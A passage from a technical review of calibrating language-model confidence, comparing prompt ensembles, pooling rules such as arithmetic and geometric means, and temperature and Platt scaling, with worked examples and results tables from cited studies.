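The first step fails if a variant changes the question, as the careless paraphrase did earlier. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tested this on 24 scenarios in which a model had to weigh evidence. When paraphrases preserved the information, the model's probabilities stayed within a preset margin in at least 93.8% of cases. Reordering the evidence, which also preserves the information, affected the probabilities more.

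That result supports the first step of the argument but weakens the second. If careful paraphrases barely change the model's probabilities, they also reproduce the original prompt's errors, so averaging them changes little. Variants that depart further from the original wording produce more disagreement but are more likely to change the question. A developer therefore needs changes that preserve the meaning but still affect the model's probabilities, such as reordering the answer options.

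Some apparent differences in confidence between variants are also artefacts of measurement. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that renormalising the letter probabilities changed ECE by an average of 0.085 when they reordered the instructions, but by 0.247 when they added three solved examples. The added examples spread the first token's probability over more continuations, so the raw probability of the answer letter can be low even when it is clearly higher than that of the other letters. The procedure described earlier avoids this problem by renormalising within each variant.

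The link between disagreement and error is the step with the least certain support. Weng and colleagues found more errors on inputs with higher dispersion, but other evidence is less encouraging. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts, using 440 combinations of model and concept. Within a model, consistency on a concept did not predict vulnerability to known mistakes. Across models, those that were more consistent were also more vulnerable, after adjusting for benchmark performance. The prompts were related uses of a concept, not rewordings of one question, so the result casts some doubt on the link but does not refute it.

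When answer options are permuted, a systematic preference for one position cannot be relied on to reveal the hardest questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four commercial models in which Tamba could detect position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Outside that range, answers may still vary with the order of the options.

Averaging lowers confidence wherever prompt variants disagree, including where confidence was already right. Suppose nine variants give the correct answer a probability of 0.95 and one bad template gives it 0.05. The mean is 0.86, even if the model answers nearly all such questions correctly under the other nine. A template that fails on easy and hard questions alike lowers confidence without making it more informative.

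### Misconceptions that every variant shares

Averaging doesn't correct learned mistakes that the model repeats under every wording. Suppose all ten variants agree on every question in group B, although only 55 of the 100 answers are right. The mean confidence is still 0.95, the same as with one prompt, so the ensemble is just as overconfident after ten queries per question.

A mixture of errors can be worse. Suppose all ten variants share the misconceptions behind 30 of the 45 wrong answers in group B but split six to four on the other 70 questions, of which the model gets 55 right. The ensemble now has 130 answers at 0.95 confidence, with an accuracy of 0.73, and 70 answers at 0.59 confidence, with an accuracy of 0.79. ECE is 0.21, slightly above the single prompt's 0.20. AUROC is 0.47, worse than chance, because the less confident answers are right more often than the more confident ones.

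Such errors are common enough to matter. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and all 15 further samples have the same meaning. Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports the earlier paper's results for a detector based on how widely the samples spread across different meanings. The detector's AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but only 0.46 for self-consistent ones.

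Althoubi also tested whether reasoning makes errors more alike, using Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, two wrong answers to the same question from the 8-billion-parameter model matched with probability 0.65 without reasoning and 0.77 with it. Errors spread evenly over the three wrong options would match about a third of the time. The probability rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. Each model used the same weights in both modes, so the weights cannot explain the increase.

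Both of these experiments sample repeatedly from one prompt, so they do not show how many of the errors would survive rewording. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) comes closer, finding that confident errors often recurred across prompts. For the most confident model tested, GPQA answers with at least 80% agreement were still wrong 48% of the time. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options, and permuting the options can expose that part.

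### What averaging guarantees

Two guarantees hold even if every step of the argument above fails. The first concerns log loss. Let p_1, …, p_R be the probabilities that the variants give to the true answer, and let p̄ be their mean. The function −ln p is convex, and Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function:

$$-\ln \bar{p} \;\le\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} -\ln p_r$$

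The ensemble's log loss on any question is therefore no higher than the average log loss of its variants.

For squared error, the size of the gain is known exactly. Let p_r now be the probability that variant r gives to one particular answer, with y equal to 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Writing each error p_r − y as (p_r − p̄) + (p̄ − y), squaring and averaging over the variants gives

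$$(\bar{p}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(p_r-y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(p_r-\bar{p})^2$$

because the deviations from the mean add up to zero and the cross term disappears. The mean's squared error equals the variants' average squared error minus their variance.

For example, two prompt variants might assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to a wrong answer, for which the outcome is 0. Their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, and the variance of their probabilities is 0.04. The mean probability is 0.7, and its squared error is 0.49, which equals the average squared error minus the variance (0.53 − 0.04). The variants' average log loss is 1.50, and the log loss of the mean probability is 1.20.

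The same calculation explains the improvement in group B. The variants there have an average squared error of 0.4435. Subtracting the variance of the ten probabilities, 0.1944, gives the ensemble's error of 0.2491.

More variants also help on average. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) proves that adding members never raises the expected loss of an averaged prediction, provided that the loss is convex and there is no reason to expect one member to do better than another. Drawing prompts at random from a pool meets the second condition. The Brier score and log loss are convex, but the error rate is not. Adding members eventually lowers the error rate on questions that a very large ensemble would get right and raises it on questions that the ensemble would get wrong.

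In the earlier example where 20% of templates are bad, using three random templates instead of one raises the error rate from 20% to 49%. Expected log loss still falls from 0.88 to 0.61, because the ensemble's wrong answers are much less confident. Using three templates would therefore be worse for a developer who needs only the answer, but could be better for someone who uses the probabilities.

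These guarantees do not extend to ECE, because it is not a sum of separate losses on each question. The ensemble can also do worse than the best single prompt. In the example with 0.9 and 0.5, the second variant alone has a squared error of 0.25, about half the ensemble's. A developer with labels might identify the best prompt and use it alone. Without labels, the choice is effectively random, so its expected loss is the average across the prompts, which the ensemble is guaranteed to match or beat.

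### How averaging can overshoot

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated whenever at least two distinct forecasts have nonzero weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are too far from 0 and 1.

Suppose two forecasters predict an event that happens half the time. Each always states either 0.8 or 0.2, each is perfectly calibrated, and their evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed. If both state 0.8, each piece of evidence favours the event by 4 to 1, so together they favour it by 16 to 1:

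$$\frac{16}{16+1} \approx 0.94$$

Suppose two prompts each yield a confidence of 0.8 in an answer, based on independent evidence and starting from even odds. Their average is still 0.80, which is too low because the two pieces of evidence together justify more confidence than either alone. When one prompt yields 0.8 and the other 0.2, the evidence cancels, and the average of 0.50 is correct.

The forecasters agree 68% of the time, so the averaged forecast has an ECE of 0.68 × 0.14, or about 0.10, whereas each forecaster alone had an ECE of zero. The Brier score improves from 0.160 to 0.131, as the variance result implies, so averaging has made the forecasts more informative but less calibrated.

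Multiplying the odds is correct for these forecasters, but it would make the combined answer from prompt variants far too confident. Ten variants at 0.8 would give odds of about a million to one, although all ten use the same weights and mostly repeat the same evidence. If their evidence is identical, the right combined answer is 0.8. Real variants probably fall between identical and independent evidence, much closer to identical.

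Wu and Gales connect the overshoot to accuracy. If the members of an ensemble are calibrated overall, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, and the ensemble's confidence cannot be higher than that average. If the ensemble is more accurate than its members are on average, it must therefore be underconfident, with confidence lower than its accuracy.

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, observed this in neural networks that classify images into 100 categories. They averaged separately trained networks, with and without first fitting a temperature to each one. In the table, the Brier score adds up the squared differences over all categories.

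| Predictions | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Average of uncorrected networks | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of temperature-scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average of uncorrected networks, then one temperature | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

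Averaging reduced ECE when the networks were overconfident and raised it sixfold when they were already well calibrated. Even the badly underconfident ensemble had a lower log loss and Brier score than its members had on average, because both scores are convex in the predicted probabilities.

Training methods that reduce confidence can cause the same problem. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) studied Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Earlier work had found that Mixup improves the calibration of a single network, but combining it with any of three kinds of ensemble made calibration worse, because both methods lower confidence. Strong label smoothing had a similar effect. Their remedy, CAMixup, applies Mixup only to the categories in which the network is currently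 overconfident. On ImageNet, a large image benchmark, this lowered the ensemble's ECE from 2.1% with ordinary Mixup to 1.5%, with almost the same accuracy.

Both experiments used image classifiers, and their results probably overstate the risk of underconfidence for prompt ensembles. Separately trained networks make more varied mistakes than one language model under several prompts, so averaging them raises accuracy more and makes underconfidence more likely. Many instruction-tuned models also start out much more overconfident than these classifiers. Underconfidence is a more realistic concern for base models, and for tuned models whose developers have already repaired their calibration with label smoothing or further training.

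### Other ways to pool the probabilities

One alternative to the arithmetic mean is the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln p_{r,k}\right)$$

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all options. This is equivalent to averaging the logits and applying softmax. A majority vote counts how many variants choose each answer and can use the winner's share of the votes as its confidence. Maximum pooling takes the highest probability that any variant gives to each option and rescales these values to add up to 1.

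The table applies the rules to three examples. The last column is the earlier question, where the model gives option X a probability of 0.923 when it comes first and 0.571 when it comes second. Without position bias, its confidence in X would be 0.80.

| Rule | Ten variants agree at 0.95 | Variants split six to four | Two option orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
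| Share of votes | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Correct value | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The geometric mean recovers 0.80 exactly because the bias triples the odds in one order and divides them by three in the other. The odds are 12 to 1 and 4 to 3, and the square root of 12 × 4/3 is 4. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) gives the general proof. Suppose the logit of option i in position j is c_i + b_j, where c_i depends on the content and b_j on the position. If each option occupies each of K positions once, its average log probability is

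$$c_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} b_j - \text{constant}$$

The last two terms are the same for every option, so softmax cancels them and only the content remains.

*BayesBench* (2026) instead assumes that each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability, in which case the arithmetic mean removes the bias exactly. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) had already averaged probabilities over option orders as a strong baseline for removing bias. The logit assumption is more plausible near the extremes, since adding 0.10 to a probability of 0.95 would push it above 1, but it is still an approximation. Rotating the options mostly preserves which ones are neighbours, so averaging over rotations cannot cancel an effect that depends on them.

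The geometric mean has its own guarantee. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that each loss has a matching pooling rule, for which the ensemble's loss is the members' average loss minus a measure of their diversity. Squared error goes with the arithmetic mean, and Kullback–Leibler divergence with the geometric mean. For the log loss of a single answer, this becomes

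$$-\ln g_y = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}-\ln p_{r,y} \;-\; \ln\frac{1}{Z}$$

where y is the true answer. Z is never more than 1, so the last term is a gain, and it is the same whichever answer turns out to be right. For the variants at 0.9 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.75 and the gain is 0.11.

With the geometric mean, one very low probability can outweigh several moderate ones. If two good templates give an answer 0.70 and a bad one gives it 0.05, the arithmetic mean is 0.48, while the geometric mean, renormalized over two options, is 0.40. A single probability of zero rules out an option. The geometric mean is therefore better suited to option permutations, where the bias is systematic and balances out across the orders, than to a collection of untested templates.

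Voting limits the influence of a bad template, but it ignores how confident each variant was, so unanimous agreement gives a confidence of 1 even if every variant had only 0.6. Maximum pooling uses only the highest confidence for each answer, which gives a single variant much more influence. In a ten-variant ensemble on a yes/no question, one dissenting variant at 0.95 lowers the confidence to 0.50 even when the other nine also reach 0.95.

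*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares three of these rules on Flan-T5 Large, an instruction-tuned model with 783 million parameters. Its majority rule picks the answer with the highest total probability among the variants that chose it, rather than the answer with the most votes, then averages the probabilities of only those variants. The table gives ECE with varied templates on four tasks: five-level sentiment (SST-5), the topic of sentences in party manifestos, hate speech, and natural language inference (ANLI).

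| Task | Solved examples in prompt | Single prompt | Arithmetic mean | Majority | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | None | 0.142 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.078 |
| | Three | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.203 | 0.136 |
| Manifestos | None | 0.432 | 0.335 | 0.437 | 0.262 |
| | Three | 0.476 | 0.366 | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Hate speech | None | 0.318 | 0.302 | 0.320 | 0.269 |
| | Three | 0.271 | 0.236 | 0.275 | 0.194 |
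| ANLI | None | 0.356 | 0.360 | 0.364 | 0.342 |
| | Three | 0.351 | 0.349 | 0.351 | 0.338 |

Maximum pooling had the lowest ECE in every row, the arithmetic mean usually helped, and the majority rule made almost no difference. The rules' definitions explain much of this. The majority rule averages only the variants that agree with the winning answer, so it discards the disagreement that would have lowered confidence. If the variants split six to four, each with 0.95 confidence, the rule still returns 0.95.

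Maximum pooling succeeded mainly because the model was so overconfident. Without solved examples, Flan-T5 classified only about 21% of the manifesto sentences correctly, yet its ECE was 0.43, so almost any rule that flattens the probabilities would have helped. Maximum pooling tends to flatten them further as the number of variants grows, whether or not the model is still overconfident. Li and colleagues note that its rescaling makes extreme probabilities less extreme, which helps here but would worsen the calibration of a model that was already well calibrated.

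The ECE figures also warrant some caution. Li and colleagues report an ECE of 0.907 and an accuracy of 94.7% on SST-2, a two-option sentiment task. With two options, the top answer always has at least 0.5 confidence, so ECE at that accuracy cannot exceed about 0.53. The ensemble experiments don't include SST-2, but the other ECE figures may come from the same calculation.

### Fitting a temperature before or after pooling

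A developer with labels can combine an ensemble with temperature scaling, but the order affects the result. In the example with groups A and B, the best temperature for the original prompt was 2.68, which turns 0.95 into 0.75 and 0.05 into 0.25. If the developer applies that temperature to every variant and then averages, the confidences are 0.75 in group A and 0.55 in group B. Group B's confidence is now exactly right, but group A's is 0.20 too low, and ECE is 0.10. If the developer averages first, the confidences are 0.95 and 0.59, and the best temperature for them is about 1.03, so ECE stays at about 0.02.

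Calibrating each variant first corrects the same overconfidence twice, once with the temperature and again by averaging. Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend pooling first and calibrating afterwards, which in their table gives an ECE of 3.4% instead of 13.2%. They also tested applying one shared temperature to all the networks before pooling, chosen to minimise the loss of the pooled predictions, and this worked about as well as pooling first. The chosen temperature left the individual networks slightly overconfident, and averaging removed the excess. The temperature therefore needs to be fitted to the ensemble's predictions rather than to those of its members.

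The best temperature for an ensemble may be below 1. It was in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, because averaging had made the predictions underconfident. A developer who averages predictions before temperature scaling should therefore drop the safeguard of requiring a temperature of at least 1.

With the geometric mean, dividing every variant's logits by the same temperature T before averaging gives the same result as dividing by T afterwards. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters, and a temperature applied before averaging can change the ensemble's answer. As T approaches zero, each variant puts all its probability on one option, and the mean becomes a majority vote. As T becomes very large, the mean ranks the options in the same order as the geometric mean does. If three templates give the correct answer probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.05, applying a temperature of 0.5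 before averaging raises its mean probability from 0.48 to 0.56, so the ensemble gets the question right. No temperature applied after averaging could change the ensemble's answer.

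## Prompt ensembles and temperature scaling compared

Hua, Svegliato and colleagues compared the two corrections directly in *Calibrating Black Box LLMs with Prompt Variations*. They tested text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on the same questions with neither correction, with each one alone, and with both. In later experiments with newer models and stronger controls, the better correction depends on whether the developer has labels and on how closely the labelled examples resemble the inputs the model will face.

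### Each correction alone, and both together

The researchers, from UCLA, UC Berkeley and Google, drew 100 questions at random from each of nine multiple-choice datasets. Six were MMLU subjects, and the others covered elementary science (OpenbookQA), logical reasoning (LogiQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The model paraphrased each question several ways and answered every paraphrase, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. To combine this with temperature scaling, they applied a temperature to the average.

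| Correction | ECE, all 900 questions | ECE, average of nine datasets | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 0.136 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Paraphrases | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Temperature | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.039 | 0.057 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Temperature scaling alone reduced ECE more than paraphrasing alone, and combining the two gave the lowest ECE. Hua and colleagues report that the combination cut ECE by over 70% across all the datasets. That is true when the 900 questions are pooled, but pooling lets overconfidence in one dataset cancel underconfidence in another. The average ECE over the nine datasets fell by 58%, and only two datasets improved by 70% or more. On the marketing questions from MMLU, temperature scaling alone did best, lowering ECE from 0.037 to 0.024, while the combination left it at 0.037.

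Adding paraphrases to temperature scaling improved the Brier score much less, from 0.22 to 0.21. Nearly all of this improvement came from TruthfulQA, LogiQA and physics, the three datasets where the model got only about half the questions right. The score fell by 0.04 to 0.06 on those datasets and changed by at most 0.01 on the other six. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy on six datasets and raised it on none, so some paraphrases were probably harder to answer than the original questions or changed their meaning.

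Hua and colleagues do not report the temperature, the data they fitted it on, or the number of paraphrases. If they fitted the temperature on the test questions, the results are only slightly too favourable, because a single parameter cannot overfit 900 questions by much. It would matter more if they used one temperature for all nine datasets, because separate temperatures might have left less for the paraphrases to correct. They may have done so, since temperature scaling only reduced the ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.235 to 0.174, a small improvement for a temperature fitted to that dataset.

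### Predicting a temperature without labels

Temperature scaling normally needs labels from the task at hand, while a prompt ensemble needs none. *Thermometer* narrows this difference by learning from other tasks. A small network ψ reads the language model's hidden state h for each unlabelled question and outputs a temperature. The average over the N questions becomes the temperature for the whole task:

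$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(h_n)$$

The researchers trained the network on labelled tasks by minimising the log loss that its temperatures produced, with a mild penalty for implausible values. For MMLU, they trained it on 56 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. At test time, the method slows the language model by only about 0.5%. Using a separate temperature for each question worked slightly worse than using the average temperature for the task.

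The researchers compared this method with CAPE, which in their version averages over permutations of the options. They also tested a simpler alternative, fitting one ordinary temperature on the other tasks. The table gives ECE for Llama 2 7B Chat and Flan-T5 XL. BIG-bench is a varied collection of language tasks. MRQA contains reading comprehension questions with free-text answers, so they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

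| Correction | Llama, MMLU | Llama, BIG-bench | Llama, MRQA | Flan-T5, MMLU | Flan-T5, BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.127 | 0.181 | 0.192 |
| CAPE | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.067 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| One temperature from other tasks | 0.119 | 0.087 | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.121 |
| Predicted temperature | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Temperature from the test task | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.043 |

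Option permutations lowered ECE everywhere, but on MMLU and BIG-bench even a temperature borrowed from other tasks lowered it much more. On MRQA the two methods were about equal. Log loss followed a similar pattern. For Llama on MMLU, it was 1.76 without correction, 1.54 with CAPE and 1.25 with the borrowed temperature. On BIG-bench, CAPE slightly raised Llama's log loss, from 1.54 to 1.57. This can happen because averaging guarantees an improvement only over the average permutation, and the original order may be better than average.

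The borrowed temperature did well here because the tasks were similar, with all 57 MMLU subjects using the same four-option format. By contrast, the temperature that Jin and colleagues fitted on general instructions made two models' calibration worse. The comparison also favours the temperatures, which use thousands of labelled questions from other tasks, while CAPE uses none. The researchers did not test CAPE with temperature scaling added.

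Predicting the temperature helps only when few labels from the task are available. On MMLU, the predicted temperature gave a lower ECE than an ordinary fitted one only with fewer than about 30 labelled questions.

*Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* varies the options' content instead of their order. It replaces the text of the model's chosen option with "All other options are wrong" and asks again. If the model is confident in its first answer, it should pick the replacement. If it picks a different option, the method removes that option and repeats the question. This produces a ranking in which each option has twice the weight of the next. The method combines these weights with how much the model's answers vary over ten samples.

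For Llama 2 13B Chat, this reduced average ECE on four benchmarks from 0.185 with ordinary token probabilities to 0.076. The weight of two has an effect similar to a temperature. Raising it to five increased ECE to 0.134, and the researchers tested these settings on the same four benchmarks. The correction can also make a model underconfident. For GPT-4 Turbo on ARC-Challenge, ECE was 0.067 when confidence was the share of sampled answers and 0.127 with the new method. Accuracy was 92.8%, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.072 of the 0.127, and the rest must be underconfidence. The main comparisons show that changing the options provides information about confidence, but they do not include a temperature fitted on labels, so they do not show that the method beats temperature scaling.

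### Fifteen wordings of a safety check

Weng and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, using the 15 safety prompts and seven vision-language models described earlier. They tested each model on UnsafeBench, which contains images, and HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with text queries, for a total of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The labels for fitting all came from 8,109 UnsafeBench training examples, and the test sets were 2,037 other UnsafeBench examples and 4,031 from HoliSafe-Bench.

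Individual prompts were badly overconfident. The prompt with the median log loss in each combination had an average confidence 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points above its accuracy. Its log loss was also worse in every case than if it had given every input a 50% chance of being unsafe.

To test whether disagreement predicts error, they sorted the inputs by how much each input's 15 probabilities varied. The tenth with the most variation had a higher error rate than the tenth with the least in all 14 combinations. For Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, the rates were 45.8% and 16.6%.

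Part of this link is arithmetic. If six prompts answer "safe" and nine answer "unsafe", then six or nine of them are wrong, so the error rate on that input is either 40% or 60%. The error rate where the prompts agree is more informative. For Gemma 3 12B on HoliSafe-Bench, the prompts gave the same answer on essentially all of the least dispersed tenth of inputs, but 29.5% of those answers were wrong. Averaging over these 15 prompts cannot correct such errors.

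When the researchers set aside the most uncertain inputs, choosing them by the entropy of the averaged probability usually left fewer errors among the rest than choosing them by dispersion. Someone who has already computed the average therefore has little reason to use dispersion as a separate signal.

The average had lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations, even though the researchers used the test labels to find that prompt. Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the average's log loss is no higher than the mean log loss of the individual prompts. The average also had lower ECE than the best single prompt in ten combinations.

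The gain came more from moderating extreme probabilities than from ranking inputs better. The average had a higher AUROC than the median prompt in only nine of the 14 combinations. Among 13 pooling rules that need no labels, the arithmetic mean had the lowest log loss in 12 combinations, while averaging the logits, which amounts to a normalized geometric mean, ranked about tenth. This supports the earlier argument that the geometric mean is a poor choice for untested templates.

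### How many prompts are enough

Weng and colleagues also measured how the gain grows with the number of prompts. For each size in the table, they tried every set of that size from the pool of 15 prompts. The figures are averages over the 14 combinations, and the last column gives the median set's improvement in log loss as a share of the full ensemble's.

| Prompts | Median log loss | 10th to 90th percentile | Median ECE | Share of gain |
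|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.536 | 1.169–2.070 | 0.252 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.024 | 0.661–1.283 | 0.177 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0.641–1.110 | 0.158 | 76% |
| 7 | 0.831 | 0.641–1.015 | 0.148 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.684 | 0.653–0.908 | 0.135 | 100% |
| 15 | 0.684 | – | 0.136 | 100% |

Three prompts gave most of the full ensemble's benefit with a fifth of the compute, but with so few, the result depends heavily on which prompts the developer uses. The best tenth of three-prompt sets did better than the full ensemble, while the worst tenth had a log loss of 1.283 or more. Larger sets mainly reduce the risk of choosing a poor set. Going from ten prompts to 15 left the median unchanged but removed the remaining risk of a set with a log loss near 0.9.

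Batch calibration also needs no labels, and it takes less compute than an ensemble because it corrects a single prompt using a batch of unlabelled inputs. It subtracts the batch's average log odds from each input's log odds, which removes an overall lean toward "safe" or "unsafe". On a randomly chosen prompt, it lowered average log loss only from 1.37 to 1.28, compared with 0.68 for the average of 15 prompts.

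### One calibrated prompt against a calibrated ensemble

Labels let a developer choose a good prompt and correct its confidence. Weng and colleagues tried each prompt with no correction, temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling adds a constant to temperature scaling:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

With b = 0, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any function that never decreases. For each model, the researchers used cross-validation to choose the combination of prompt and correction with the lowest log loss. They repeatedly fitted on four-fifths of the training examples and scored on the remaining fifth. They chose a correction for the 15-prompt average in the same way.

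The table averages the results over seven models. The constant forecast gives every input a 40.3% chance of being unsafe, which is the share of unsafe inputs in the training data.

| Method | Queries | Log loss, UnsafeBench | ECE, UnsafeBench | Log loss, HoliSafe-Bench | ECE, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 0 | 0.666 | 0.022 | 0.685 | 0.026 |
| Average, uncorrected | 15 | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
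| One selected prompt, calibrated | 1 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |
| Average, calibrated | 15 | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |

On new examples from UnsafeBench, the single calibrated prompt had a lower log loss than the calibrated average for all seven models, and it used one query instead of 15. On HoliSafe-Bench, the calibrated average did better for six of the seven.

Averaging's advantage on the new benchmark is less certain than that count suggests. Only four of the six differences were larger than sampling noise, and Gemma alone accounts for about half of the average gap between 0.651 and 0.680. The experiment also tested only one transfer, from one safety benchmark to another. Averaging could still plausibly transfer better, because a prompt chosen for its results on one benchmark may have done well partly because of that benchmark's peculiarities.

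On HoliSafe-Bench, the constant forecast had a lower log loss than the uncorrected average for five of the seven models, and the single calibrated prompt barely beat the constant forecast on average. The constant forecast also had the lowest ECE on both benchmarks, although it does not separate safe inputs from unsafe ones. The uncorrected average separates them with an AUROC of about 0.73, but its confidence is still too extreme.

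The search never selected temperature scaling. It selected Platt scaling for all seven averages and five of the seven single prompts, and isotonic regression for the other two single prompts. Correcting a prompt that is biased toward "unsafe" on every input requires the constant b, which temperature scaling lacks. For the 15-prompt average, though, temperature scaling lowered log loss as much as Platt scaling did, by 0.075 across the 14 combinations. Averaging may already cancel some of the individual prompts' biases.

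A developer should choose the prompt and its correction together. When the researchers chose prompts by uncorrected log loss, the ones selected for Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma ranked inputs worse than chance, with training AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.37. Qwen's prompt misclassified 58.7% of the training inputs, compared with 30.8% for the median prompt, but its errors were far less often highly confident. Log loss penalizes confident errors so heavily that the less accurate prompt scored better. Calibration can fix excessive confidence, so good ranking matters more when choosing a prompt.

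### False alarms on new data

A safety filter also needs a threshold for blocking inputs. Weng and colleagues set each threshold so that the filter blocked at most 5% of the safe inputs in the UnsafeBench training data, then left it unchanged.

On new UnsafeBench examples, the calibrated single prompt blocked 5.1% of safe inputs and the calibrated average blocked 6.0%. On HoliSafe-Bench, these rates rose to 19.5% and 17.4%, more than three times the target. The rates also varied widely between models, from 2.6% to 27.0% for the uncorrected average.

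Calibrating the average did not change its false alarm rates, which were 6.0% and 17.4% both before and after. Platt scaling keeps the inputs in the same order, so a threshold that blocks a given share of the training inputs blocks the same inputs with or without the correction. A developer who moves a filter to new data therefore has to check the threshold on labelled examples from that data, even if the probabilities seem well calibrated.

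### Long lists of options

Every prompt in the safety experiments had the same two labels. Position bias can have a larger effect when there are more options, and *AnyJev Technical Report* measures the separate contributions of rotating the options and fitting a temperature. Eleven open-weight models sorted banking requests into 20 categories and online discussion posts into 20 topics, with 300 test items per task. A third task, detecting attempts to hijack a model's instructions, had only two options.

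The method first runs every rotation of the options and combines the results with the geometric mean. It then corrects for the model's general bias toward certain letters, which it estimates from unlabelled inputs. Finally, it fits one temperature on labelled examples. The table gives averages over the models, excluding three from the two-option task because they put too little probability on the answer labels.

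| Measure | Step | Banking, 20 options | Discussion posts, 20 options | Hijack attempts, 2 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One order | 0.665 | 0.609 | 0.720 |
| | All rotations | 0.737 | 0.668 | 0.733 |
| | With letter correction | 0.752 | 0.675 | 0.762 |
| Answers that change when the list is reversed | One order | 0.328 | 0.334 | 0.180 |
| | All rotations | 0.138 | 0.183 | 0.000 |
| ECE | One order | 0.251 | 0.276 | 0.202 |
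| | Rotations and letter correction | 0.223 | 0.285 | 0.170 |
| | With temperature | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.095 |

Rotating the options mainly improved the answers. On both 20-option tasks, it raised accuracy and reduced the effect of reversing the list for all eleven models. Much of the average gain in accuracy came from SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model whose accuracy on discussion posts rose from 26% to 61%. Without it, the average gains would be about 5 points on banking requests and 3 on discussion posts, instead of 7 and 6.

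The improvement in calibration came mainly from temperature scaling. Before scaling, ECE had barely changed, even though accuracy had risen by 7 to 9 points on the 20-option tasks. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence on banking requests must also have risen, from about 0.92 to 0.97.

The geometric mean can cause such a rise because its confidence can exceed the average of its members. For example, one rotation might give three options probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and another might give them 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. The arithmetic mean keeps the first option at 0.90. The geometric mean raises it to 0.94 because the rotations give different probabilities to the other two options, which lowers the combined probability of each.

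Two other tests isolate the rotations' effect on ECE, which the 20-option results combine with that of the letter correction. On 213 public questions from JevBench, which have two to six options each, rotations changed the average ECE of eight models from 0.249 to 0.242. Adding temperature scaling lowered it to 0.126. On the 46,320 decisions in BEV Decision Mix, rotations lowered ECE from 0.070 to 0.049 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.198 to 0.191 for Qwen3-32B. Accuracy rose by less than one point in all these tests, which is consistent with position bias mattering less in short lists.

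The other two steps can make results worse. On BEV Decision Mix, the letter correction lowered accuracy by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger, probably because some answers really are more common than others there. On JevBench, temperature scaling raised ECE for Granite 3.3 8B from 0.270 to 0.301, though this may be noise. The researchers suggest that Granite is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, which a single temperature cannot correct.

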